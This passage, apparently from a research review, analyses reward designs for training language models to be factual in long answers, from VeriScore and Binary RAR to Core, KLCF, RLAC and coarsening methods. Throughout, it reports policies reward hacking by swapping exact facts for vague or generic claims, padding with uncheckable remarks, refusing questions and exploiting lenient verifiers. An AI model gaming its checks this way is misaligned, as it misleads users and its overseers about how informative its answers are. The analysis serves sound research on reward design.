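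The version of VeriScore in this experiment also closes one of the loopholes in the extraction rules. Its prompt instructs the extractor to turn hedged statements into claims, so "may be used for" yields a claim about the usual use if documentation or user reports discuss it. Opinions, advice and pure speculation stay exempt. Claims with no clear subject, such as one about an unidentified "Emily", get the label "inconclusive". Only supported claims earn credit, so ambiguity lowers the policy's reward. The model still wrote high-level text after training, which fits the earlier calculation that the generic claim earns the highest reward even when the extractor and verifier work correctly.

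On biographies, Binary RAR cut the number of claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Of the net 16.4 claims removed, 16.2 were unsupported. Indiscriminate shortening would have removed far more correct claims, so this is the best evidence that a model can learn to leave out mainly what it doesn't know. However, the number of correct claims would also have stayed the same or risen if training had turned "born on 3 May 1931" into "born in the 1930s" in every biography. The paper doesn't compare how specific the correct claims were before and after training.

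On short questions from PopQA, the trained 8-billion-parameter model declined 55.2% of the time and attempted the rest, even though "I don't know" always earned a point. The penalty for moving away from the original model presumably kept it from declining every question. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, mostly because it declined ones it would have got wrong. When the researchers told it to make its best guess on every question, it got 20.6% right, against 20.2% before training, so training had not reduced its knowledge.

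### Loosening the hold on the original model

The researchers tested this penalty by changing its weight. With a weight of 0.003, the model hallucinated less and kept its AlpacaEval score. With a weight of 0.001, the penalty was too weak to stop the model from learning to write short, uninformative answers that contained little to contradict, and its score fell.

The main run on Qwen3-8B also used the weight of 0.001 but showed none of this damage, while the main run on Qwen3-4B used 0.003. The paper does not say which model the ablation used. If it was Qwen3-4B, then smaller models need a higher weight, and a team can't assume that a setting copied from one model is safe for another.

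*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also tried three other rewards to find out which part of the design mattered:

- Turning VeriScore into a pass or fail at 50% precision left it sensitive to the style of the answer, and the quality of general answers fell.
- Asking the verifier to rate the whole answer from 0 to 10 removed the need to extract claims, but the model learned which styles the verifier liked.
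- Paying for the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, instead of the share it supported, led the model to write true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

The last of these, conflict-only VeriScore, gives unresolved claims the same credit as supported ones. Under that rule, a vague sentence scored higher than every other option in the earlier table. In the experiment, however, the model moved towards correct but off-topic statements. The verifier labelled some claims "inconclusive" during this run, so the researchers could have checked whether unresolved claims became more common, but the paper reports only the effect on hallucination and AlpacaEval.

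The paper concludes that Binary RAR works because it judges the answer as a whole and because its reward is binary. The evidence for judging the whole answer is stronger, since making VeriScore's reward binary did not fix its problems.

### The same rewards on other models

Luo and colleagues reran both rewards on five models as baselines for their own method. Their formula for the VeriScore reward includes the detail and relevance terms, so they used the full version, not precision alone. The table gives averages over five sets of questions. Recall means the same as in F1@K.

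| Model | Precision: original | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Recall: original | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% | 79.4% | 78.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 79.9% | 81.1% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 54.6% | 63.2% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 81.0% |

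On the combined F1 score, the two smaller Qwen models gained almost nothing, and the 14-billion-parameter one gained one to two points. The Llama models gained about 4 and 6.5 points, entirely from recall. Llama-3.1-8B made many more supported claims after training but was no more precise. On the Factory questions, its precision under the VeriScore reward fell from 58.9% to 50.1%, while its recall rose from 59.8% to 84.4%.

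This is hard to reconcile with the original results. Chen and colleagues raised the precision of the same Llama model by 23 points, and Binary RAR cut the share of unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 76.2% to 45.8%. In the rerun, Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. One reason may be that Luo and colleagues used a more lenient checker, which leaves less room for a model to improve. They used GPT-5 to extract and verify claims, and it accepted 58.9% of the original Llama model's claims on the Factory questions, while Chen and colleagues' version of VeriScore accepted 22.2%. Luo and colleagues also first trained the Llama models to reason before answering, which may explain part of those models' gain in recall.

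In the rerun, recall rose in three of the five models, which weakens the idea that training on these rewards always makes models say less. This rise doesn't show whether the extra claims were informative, because a general truth raises recall by as much as an exact date.

### Requiring support for every claim

Binary RAR doesn't penalize claims that the evidence doesn't mention. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that does. A long answer gets 1 point if the reference documents support every claim in it and 0 otherwise, so a claim that the documents neither support nor contradict reduces the score to 0, just as a contradicted claim does. The judge is told to be extremely strict and to label a sentence "unsupported" unless a clear excerpt backs it.

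The same prompt has a fourth label for sentences that need no evidence, such as opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers. These sentences never affect the point. The reward therefore penalises undocumented facts heavily and uncheckable statements not at all, so a policy can only gain by replacing the first with the second.

To discourage thin answers, the researchers subtract 0.2 points from an answer that covers the question with no extra details, 0.1 from one with some further relevant information, and nothing from a rich answer. A bare answer with no errors therefore gets 0.8, while a rich one gets 1 if every claim is supported and 0 if any is not. The rich answer has the higher expected reward only if there is more than an 80% chance that all its claims are supported. If each claim has a 5% risk of being unsupported, an answer with four claims meets that threshold and one with five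 does not. Before training, the models wrote around 20 claims per answer on open questions, so the deduction was much too small to preserve that level of detail.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, a reasoning model from Xiaomi, for 140 steps without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The table shows the number of correct claims per answer, which is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct. It covers the version they adopted, in which the judge also checks a summary of the model's reasoning.

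| Test | Model | Claims per answer, before → after | Share correct, before → after | Correct claims per answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | MiMo-7B | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1% → 27.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Open questions (LongFact) | MiMo-7B | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 91.2% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
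| Questions about a supplied document | MiMo-7B | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85.2% → 94.0% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |

On biographies, where most claims were initially wrong, the cuts mostly removed errors. On open questions, the models were already 85 to 90% correct, and they lost two or three correct claims for every wrong one. The all-or-nothing formula predicts this. The effect was stronger on questions about a supplied document, even though the models could have copied the facts from it.

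The models also began refusing to answer some questions. By the researchers' reading, the trained Qwen model refused about 30% of the biography questions and MiMo about 20%. Their response-level measure counts an answer with no claims as correct, so refusals account for part of its rise. On short questions, MiMo became more cautious before it became more accurate. Its rate of wrong answers dropped steeply in the first 40 training steps, and its accuracy only began to climb after that.

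Wang and colleagues call the brief, evasive answers reward hacking and tried two other remedies. One added a bonus when a judge found the answer more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. This did not raise the number of claims. The researchers think the judge kept preferring the shorter, more accurate answers because the original ones contained so many errors. The other remedy rewarded the ratio of claims in the new answer to claims in the original model's. Answers got longer, but accuracy was the lowest of all the variants on all three tests. Chen and colleagues' reward for the number of claims had likewise produced more claims with poor accuracy at λ = 0.1.

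The paper also compares its pass-or-fail reward with precision, the share of claims supported. Precision did slightly better on the accuracy of individual claims, and there was little difference at the level of whole answers. This is further evidence that the binary form does not explain why some results are good and others bad. A better candidate is how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. With this constraint in place, Binary RAR kept the number of correct claims in biographies, but it collapsed into short answers when the researchers loosened the constraint. Wang and colleagues trained without it, and correct content disappeared. But their reward also punishes unsettled claims, and no experiment has varied the constraint and this penalty separately.

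### Text that yields no claims

The extractor turns generic, high-level and off-topic statements into claims, and the verifier supports them. Chen and colleagues saw such statements when they read their models' answers, the Binary RAR paper reported them in models trained on VeriScore, and Amatya and colleagues counted the off-topic ones. Given the incentives, we would also expect more text that the extractor doesn't turn into claims, like the sentence about how Edda Varnholt's work changed how many people think.

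Nobody seems to have measured whether models trained on these rewards write more sentences without claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all report how many claims their models made or what share held up, and a sentence without claims affects neither number. The preference tests would catch a bad case, but they can't distinguish empty sentences from irrelevant facts. Answer length would help if the papers reported it alongside the number of claims in the same answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives claim counts for biographies and answer lengths for AlpacaEval, so the two can't be combined. Wang and colleagues came closest to having the data. Their judge labelled every sentence during training, including those that needed no evidence, so they could easily have counted these.

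Uncheckable text was never the most likely result of a reward based on precision alone, because a generic claim raises the score and a sentence the scorer skips does not. There is more reason to expect it when the reward also favours answers that look full or helpful. Chen and colleagues' main model was trained on this combination, with a judge instructed not to check facts.

Their paper prints one complete answer from that model, to the question "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" The original model had invented many details in its answer, including a fatal riot, a founder and a figure of 170,000 emergency visits a year. The trained model added the hospital's exact address, changed the founding year from 1738 to 1736 and replaced the visitor figure with a statement that the emergency department is one of the busiest in New York City. Nine of its ten bullet points end in a remark that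 adds almost nothing, such as "highlighting its ongoing relevance in contemporary healthcare". The original answer has hardly any such remarks.

A VeriScore-type extractor would skip most such remarks, so we would expect the incentives to produce this pattern. But the researchers chose this single answer to illustrate the model's accuracy, and its style may come from the worked examples used before reinforcement learning. The precision-only model, which was trained without a judge, would be the natural comparison, but the paper doesn't include its answer to the same question.

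## Giving more credit to informative claims and required facts

Factual precision gives a generic claim as much credit as an exact one, and it doesn't penalise an answer for repeating a claim. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how easy this is to exploit. The researchers asked ChatGPT for tautological, easily checked statements about the French footballer Adil Rami, repeated in paraphrase. It wrote that he is a professional football player, belongs to a football squad and plays in a football league. Models that the researchers tuned to write this way scored over 80% on factual precision without conveying anything of substance.

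### Choosing which claims count

Their remedy, Core, works between the extractor and the verifier. It takes the extractor's list of claims and passes on only those that are informative and don't repeat each other:

1. A small entailment model, which judges whether one statement follows from another, compares every pair of claims. If one claim in a pair follows from the other, Core may keep only one of them.
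2. Each claim gets a weight for how surprising it is. For biographies, the researchers wrote a list of nine statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". A second model estimates the probability P of the claim given each obvious statement. The weight is −log P, using the obvious statement that makes the claim most probable. A claim that follows from an obvious statement gets a weight just below zero.
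3. An optimiser picks the set of claims with the highest total weight that obeys the rule in step 1. A minimum share of the chosen claims must also follow from the sentences they came from, which limits the damage from extractor errors.

Suppose the extractor finds five claims in a padded biography of Edda Varnholt, and the date of birth is wrong. The probabilities are invented, and the weights use natural logarithms.

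| Claim | Probability given the obvious statements | Weight | Evidence | Does Core keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varnholt was a person. | Certain | Below 0 | Supported | No, it is on the obvious list |
| Varnholt worked in science. | 10% | 2.3 | Supported | No, it follows from "was a scientist" |
| Varnholt was a scientist. | 8% | 2.5 | Supported | Yes |
| Varnholt was born in the 1930s. | 5% | 3.0 | Supported | No, it follows from the exact date |
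| Varnholt was born on 3 May 1931. | 0.001% | 11.5 | Contradicted | Yes |

Ordinary factual precision is four out of five, or 80%. Core keeps two claims, one of them false, so the score drops to 50%.

Core also uses the weights to choose between a whole statement and its parts. A model that doesn't know how a coin landed could write that it landed heads and tails. If the extractor splits this into two claims, one is true and the answer scores 50%. Core keeps the whole statement if its weight is greater than the combined weight of the parts, and since the whole statement is false, the answer then scores 0.

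To test Core, Jiang and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write padded text. They tuned one version of each model to make empty statements and another to repeat easy facts. The table shows the factual precision of the biographies these versions wrote.

| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
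|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, empty statements | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, empty statements | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2's uninformative text beats the ordinary Mistral biographies by 28 points on FActScore. With Core, the ordinary Mistral text scores higher in every comparison, including those on entertainment, geography and medicine. The smallest margin is 48.3% to 43.6%, from an extractor that splits biographies more finely. Core also lowers the score of ordinary medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, so it removes some claims that deserve credit.

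In a second experiment, the researchers falsified about half of the true claims in good biographies and then added padding. With fewer than ten padding sentences, the corrupted biographies outscored the originals under FActScore, but they never scored as high under Core.

### Why the decade still beats the date

Core uses its weights only to choose claims, then counts every chosen claim equally. Jiang and colleagues note that an uninformative claim stays in as long as it doesn't conflict with a better one or follow from the obvious list. In the Varnholt example, the policy can therefore delete the exact date and keep "born in the 1930s", which leaves two supported claims out of two and raises the score from 50% to 100%. Core protects against padding, but it still leaves an incentive to replace a risky fact with a safer, less specific version.

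A reward could also use the weights in the score. *MAD-Fact* (2025) does this for evaluation. It weights claims by importance and divides the total weight of the true claims by the total weight of all claims. The earlier answer, with 8 supported claims and 2 contradicted ones, scores 0.800. If an exact date weighs three times as much as any other claim and has a 90% chance of support, adding it gives an expected score of 10.7/13, or 0.823. Adding a generic claim with a 98% chance gives 0.816. If the date has only a 60% chance, it lowers the expected score to 0.754, compared with 0.782 at ordinary weight. The extra weight enlarges both the gain and the loss, so the date still has to be more reliable than the rest of the answer to raise the score.

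A weighted sum is less strict. If a supported claim adds its weight to the score and a contradicted one subtracts it, the same date adds 3(2p − 1) points on average, where p is its chance of being right, and the generic claim adds 0.96. Stating the date then gives a higher expected score than the generic claim if p is above 66%.

### Surprise and importance

An unusual fact can be irrelevant. It is more surprising that Varnholt's office was on the fourth floor than that she was a scientist, but few readers would want to know where her office was. Core can multiply a claim's weight by a yes-or-no judgement of relevance, which would remove the claim about the office but wouldn't distinguish a central fact from a minor one.

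Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, collected long answers to 6,733 questions and had a language model delete or falsify the most important piece of information in each. Answers with the deletion got about the same FActScore as the originals, and the falsified ones scored only 5 to 7% lower. Answers to questions with one correct reply, such as how many planets the solar system has, contained about 22 claims on average, so the reply itself was a small part of the score.

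One question is which tribe Geronimo belonged to. The edited answer still describes him as a respected warrior who resisted US and Mexican campaigns, all of which can be true, but it no longer mentions the Apache and so doesn't answer the question.

As a remedy, Wanner and colleagues have a language model label each claim as vital, somewhat important or less important to the question, then calculate precision over the vital claims alone. This can catch an answer that names the wrong tribe but not one that names no tribe, because the missing claim isn't on the list. To catch omissions, they have a model list the facts that a good answer needs, using source documents. *Beyond Precision* (2026) similarly measures how many facts from the sources an answer covers, weighted by relevance and salience.

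### A checklist from the model's own knowledge

With such a list, a reward can penalise an answer for leaving a fact out. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* does this in a training method called KLCF. Before reinforcement learning begins, the base model answers each training question eight times. An extractor trained on claims from the Claimify method extracts the claims in these answers, and a verifier checks each one against a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The researchers keep the supported claims and remove duplicates and unimportant items. For the model with 14 billion parameters, this reduced an average of 38 supported claims per question to a checklist of about 11 items.

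During training, another model compares each new answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent, contradictory or missing. If C, X and M are the three counts, then:

- recall is C/(C + X + M)
- precision is C/(C + X), or 0 if the answer touches on no items
- truthfulness is the average score, from 0 to 1, that a separate truthfulness model gives to all the claims in the answer, whether or not they are on the checklist

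The best version weights recall and precision at ¼ each and truthfulness at ½, with smaller terms for format, length and general quality. Training involves no searches, and scoring takes about 127 seconds per step, compared with 1,056 with FActScore.

Suppose a biography of Varnholt has 40 claims with an average truthfulness of 0.9. On an 11-item checklist it has 7 consistent items, 1 contradictory and 3 missing, and her exact date of birth is one of the missing ones. Let p be the policy's chance of getting the date right, and suppose the truthfulness model also scores the date at p. Stating it changes the expected reward by about

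0.063p − 0.035

which is positive if p is above 56%. Under precision alone, p would have to exceed the answer's average. At p = 90%, the date adds 0.021. "Born in the 1930s" adds only 0.001, provided that the checking model still marks the date as missing. This is a real change from the averaging rewards, because the exact date now earns more than the decade whenever it has better than a 58% chance of being right.

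This depends on that proviso, however, because a decade is *consistent* with a date in the ordinary sense of the word. If the checking model accepts "the 1930s" for an item that gives 3 May 1931, the decade adds 0.027 and is again the better choice. The checking model judged 73 of 81 cases correctly on the researchers' own English test set, but they don't report how it treats correct answers that are less specific than the item.

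### KLCF against rewards based on FActScore

The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-14B, an open Alibaba model. One was the base model, and the other had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In the table, the FActScore column comes from biographies and the other three from LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. Recall is measured as in F1@K, with K set to 64. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, judging on factuality and comprehensiveness.

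| Starting model | Reward | FActScore | Recall | Precision | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 46.8% | 61.4% | 68.5% | – |
| | FActScore | 54.8% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 54.7% |
| | KLCF | 61.2% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 94.6% |
| Reasoning | None | 48.7% | 40.3% | 76.0% | – |
| | FActScore | 57.6% | 40.6% | 78.0% | 29.6% |
| | FActScore and number of claims | 53.9% | 65.2% | 75.7% | 70.3% |
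| | KLCF | 55.7% | 66.8% | 78.3% | 79.3% |

KLCF gives longer answers without losing precision, which the FActScore reward alone does not do. On a second test, LongWiki, the FActScore reward also lowered recall from the base model's 66.1% to 53.2%, while KLCF raised it slightly to 68.1%.

For the reasoning model, KLCF has a smaller lead over the reward that combines FActScore with the number of claims. Adding a bonus for the number of claims recovers most of the recall, and KLCF is ahead by 1.6 points on recall, 2.6 on precision and 9 on preference. On the difficult Factory questions, the simpler reward had a slightly better F1 score. Much of the gain over FActScore therefore comes from rewarding the number of claims, and less of it comes from the checklist. Recall gives a generic claim as much credit as a date, so it doesn't measure whether KLCF's answers are more specific. The researchers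 describe one example, about the lawyer Amal Clooney, in which the untrained model's answer is vague in places and the trained model's is more specific.

When they trained with only the truthfulness term, LongFact precision rose to 79.3%, but LongWiki recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9% and GPT-4.1 preferred the answers only 36.8% of the time. The truthfulness term is another averaging reward that led a model to say less. With only the checklist terms, GPT-4.1 preferred the answers 95.0% of the time, but precision fell slightly below that of the base model on both tests.

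### Claims outside the checklist

The truthfulness term has to handle everything the checklist omits, but the model behind it was trained only on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted. Checking the 14-billion-parameter model's claims produced about 552,000 supported claims, 26,000 refuted ones and 115,000 for which Wikipedia had too little information, so the excluded group was more than four times the size of the refuted group. The truthfulness model classified 83% of test claims correctly, but the test set also contained only true and false claims.

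During reinforcement learning, this model still has to score undocumented and vague claims, without having seen examples of how to treat them. It may well score the vague ones highly, because a general statement looks more like the supported claims it learned from than the refuted ones.

The checklist also covers only part of what a good answer could include. A fact gets on it only if the base model mentions it in one of eight attempts and Wikipedia confirms it. For questions written from Wikipedia-style articles, nearly a third of the 14-billion-parameter model's claims could be neither confirmed nor refuted from Wikipedia. A true detail found only in an archive would never count toward recall and could only affect the truthfulness average. Obscure subjects are at the same disadvantage as with search-based rewards, except that here the checklist is set before training starts. The designers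 acknowledge that it isn't exhaustive, and a variant that relied on it more, by scoring truthfulness only on claims outside it, did slightly worse.

Another way is to build the list from documents. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that read web pages before answering. Its method, RioRAG, retrieves pages for each question, extracts short factual statements from each page and merges them into one checklist. The reward is the share of the checklist that the answer covers. The reward shrinks exponentially once the answer passes a set length, because without this rule the answers became very long while the reward hardly changed.

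On LongFact, RioRAG's answers contained 72.8% of the expected facts, compared with 49.6% for simple prompting with retrieved pages. Without the length rule the figure was 56.2%, and when the checklist came from whole pages instead of extracted statements it was 37.0%. On a second benchmark, hallucination fell from 37.0% to 20.9%.

Hallucination fell even though RioRAG's reward doesn't check for errors. The reward penalises false statements that aren't on the checklist, and empty ones, only when the answer is too long. The model presumably became more accurate because it could read the retrieved pages and the reward pushed it to use them. A policy that writes from memory would have no such support, and a reward for coverage alone would encourage it to guess every item on the list. RioRAG's reward also gives no credit for a correct fact that the retrieved pages don't mention.

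### Easy items and lenient checking

Checklists share a weakness with factual precision if the reward averages over the items. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer that misses a critical item can make up for the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. For example, an answer about Geronimo could miss his tribe and still cover ten minor items. Grouping items and giving credit only when an answer satisfies the whole group prevents this within the group.

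Lenient checking leads back to vague answers more directly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific checklists with either a weak or a strong verifier, then used three leading models to recheck the results. With the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly credited medical items that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

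Of 53,447 wrongly credited items, 33% involved an answer that met only part of the requirement. In 21% the answer matched the topic without making the required claim, and in 18% the verifier inferred something the answer never stated. The last two errors are the ones that would let "the 1930s" pass for a date. Both verifiers made a similar mix of errors, so a stronger one makes these mistakes less often but still makes them.

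Even with the strong verifier, judges who didn't see the checklist preferred the untrained model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less correct, concise and relevant. A checklist of required content doesn't restrict what else an answer contains, which is why KLCF needs its truthfulness term.

### Training a critic to find the weakest claim

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids lists. It trains a second model, the *critic*, alongside the policy. The critic reads a finished biography and outputs one sentence and one claim in it that it predicts is false. A validator first confirms that the sentence makes this claim, then checks the claim against Wikipedia with FActScore's method. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise, the policy gets 1 and the critic gets 0. As the policy makes fewer obvious mistakes, the critic has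 to find less obvious ones.

This saves a lot of checking. On eight-sentence biographies, Qwen3-8B reached a precision of 88.9% with about 77,000 checks. FactTune-FS, a method that verifies every claim, reached 86.7% with about 439,000.

Wu and colleagues derive the method from an all-or-nothing goal, in which an answer succeeds only if every claim in it is correct. A perfect critic would find any false claim, so the policy would receive its point only for a fully correct answer. As with Binary RAR, the policy could therefore improve its chances by replacing precise claims with generic ones.

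The researchers also tested a critic that stayed fixed while the policy trained. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, which had instructions to write eight sentences:

| Training | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Every claim checked (FactTune-FS) | 20.7 | 6.0 | 77.5% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

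The fixed critic gave the highest precision because the policy learned to state fewer facts and avoid the claims that this critic tended to pick. Wu and colleagues call this score superficial. With a trained critic, the policy made more correct claims than before training, so continuing to train the two against each other did limit the loss of content.

However, training reduced the number of claims per biography from 31.7 to 26.4 with the trained critic and 21.5 with the fixed critic. If all three models kept to eight sentences, claims per sentence fell from 4.0 to 3.3 and 2.7 respectively. Most of the removed claims were wrong, so this reduction is partly desirable. But the paper doesn't report whether the sentences became shorter or made fewer claims at the same length, and either would produce these figures.

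### Can a critic attack a vague sentence?

The paper includes a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud in which most of the eight sentences are general, such as those calling her a leading voice for a more inclusive theology and an influential figure in interfaith dialogue. Before training, the critic attacked the opening statement that she is a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it attacked the statement that she was the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, on the grounds that the prayer took place in a church hall. The trained critic had found a specific claim with a definite error and left the general sentences alone, so a policy trained on such attacks has an incentive to write more general sentences.

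The rules of the game make this likely. The critic is prompted to find the "most clearly verifiable" error. The validator rejects any claim that the sentence doesn't make, so the critic can't turn "influential" into a specific achievement and then refute that. The critic could still win against a vague sentence if Wikipedia doesn't mention the matter, because FActScore's check returns only true or false and may return false for an unsupported claim. But the same rule would let the critic win against a true fact that Wikipedia omits.

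In RLAC, the critic cannot attack a vague biography for leaving out what the reader wanted to know. A validator could accept "the biography never says where she worked" as a valid attack only if it had a list of facts that the biography should contain. A checklist would provide this list, though the critic could then attack an omission only if the checklist covered it. Without a checklist, the sentence about how Varnholt's work changed how many people think is among the safest in her biography, because it contains nothing definite for the critic to refute.

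## When a less specific statement is the right one

A reward that penalised every general statement would also penalise honest ones. Suppose the policy can reliably give the decade of Edda Varnholt's birth, the 1930s, but not the year. "Born on 3 May 1931" would then be a guess, and saying nothing about her age would withhold information a reader could use, so "born in the 1930s" is the best answer. If the policy could reliably give the exact date, the same answer would be evasive.

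### Accuracy against informativeness

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people to rank estimates of uncertain quantities and explained the rankings as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A wider estimate is more likely to be right but less informative.

*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the 1995 experiments. Participants saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and learned that the right number was 159. Although only the wider estimate contains 159, 90% preferred the narrower one. Yaniv and Foster measure error relative to the precision claimed, dividing the distance from the middle of the estimate to the truth by the estimate's width. By this measure, "140 to 150" misses by 1.4 widths and "130 to 132" misses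 by 14.

A factuality checker would reverse the participants' ranking of the two UN estimates, because the evidence contradicts "140 to 150" and supports "50 to 300". The participants' ranking shouldn't simply replace the checker's, because they knew the right answer when they chose. Someone relying on "140 to 150" would wrongly rule out the true figure of 159. But the experiment does show that a true claim can have little value to people.

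The 1997 paper also tested how people choose a level of detail. For each of 42 questions, such as the date of the first transatlantic flight, 44 students picked one of several scales (centuries, decades, single years and so on) and marked one interval on it. On every scale except the coarsest, which couldn't be wrong, their answers were right 37% to 56% of the time. Had they always used the finest scale, they would have been right 5% of the time. So the students gave coarser answers when they knew less, but not coarse enough to be reliably right. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008) reports a similar bias. People who knew too little to be both confident and informative often gave the informative answer anyway. The option to answer "don't know", when available, let them avoid this.

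### Answers at several levels of detail

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, applied the trade-off to language models. Their test, GRANOLA QA, gives each question a list of correct answers, ordered from most to least specific. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, then Essex, then England. An answer is accurate if it matches any item, and its informativeness is e^(−λ(i−1)), where i is the item's position. With λ = 0.5, these answers score 1, 0.61 and 0.37. "Earth" would be too trivial to include, because someone could give that answer without knowing whom the question is about.

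Models often give a specific answer when they can only get a coarser one right. Asked several times when Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958, with the correct year each time. Yona and colleagues therefore built DRAG, a method that samples several answers and has a model state what they have in common. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, Google's PaLM 2-M got 50% of the questions wrong and gave a correct but coarse answer to 5%. With DRAG, it got about 36% wrong and gave a correct but coarse answer to 20%. Letting the model answer "I don't know" reduced errors by about as much, but it declined about 20% of the questions, compared with 7% under DRAG.

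The gain was largest for obscure subjects, which factuality rewards also harm most. As subjects became rarer, accuracy on exact answers fell steeply, but accuracy stayed roughly flat when correct answers at any level of detail counted. Some of the gain may come from guessing, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. A model with no information about a person can still guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name.

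### Three ways to coarsen a claim

For long answers, the same adjustment has to happen claim by claim. Three recent methods do this by editing text that a model has already written. They are not training rewards, but both they and a reward would need a way to determine how coarse a claim should become and how much information it loses.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, start from the other answers the model might have given. (Jiang also led the work on Core.) Their method has four steps:

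1. Ask the model the same question 100 times and group the answers that mean the same thing.
2. Start with the largest group and add others, closest in meaning first. If the most common answer to when Brexit happened is 2020, then 2019 joins before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often.
3. After each addition, have a stronger model write one claim that holds for every answer in the set and for none outside it.
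4. Use questions with known answers to find how many of the 100 sampled answers a claim must cover to reach a chosen accuracy.

The method's answer to where Pepi Litman was born broadened from Kyiv to a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, and then to a major cultural centre anywhere in Ukraine. The method does not score specificity separately, and instead uses the number of sampled answers that a claim has to cover.

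On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose as the claims covered more possible answers. On held-out questions, it stayed near the bottom of the range that calibration guaranteed, which suggests that the method didn't make claims much vaguer than necessary. Jiang and colleagues also report that a small model with coarsened answers was more accurate than GPT-4o, which scores 38.2%. But they had changed the grading instructions to accept answers less specific than the reference, so this compares coarse answers with exact ones.

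They then trained a small Llama model on about 3,800 of these rewrites to make claims less specific to match a requested level of confidence. Applying it to biographies raised their factual precision. Their examples include a good and a bad rewrite of the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994. At "somewhat confident", the model wrote that he was born in 1994. At "confident", it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate", which is uninformative and leaves a checker nothing to look up.

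*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes Selective Abstraction, a method that uses the model's own confidence to decide how specific each claim should be. The method splits an answer into claims, and the model rates its confidence in each. For every claim below a threshold, the model writes a series of less specific versions, ending with leaving the claim out, and rates those too. The method keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, and the model then joins the chosen claims into a new text. In one of the paper's examples, Google's Bard chatbot wrongly claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope took the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Removing "very first" would have left a true and still useful sentence.

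This paper has the most careful measure of specificity of the three. Goren and colleagues count how many things of the same type a statement is true of. If N people exist in a database and n of them fit the description, the information in the claim is

1 − log n / log N

The database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" is therefore worth 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, while "is a person" is worth 0. Suppose a million of these people were born in the 1930s, 100,000 in 1931 and 270 on 3 May 1931. The decade would then be worth 0.15, the year 0.29 and the date 0.66.

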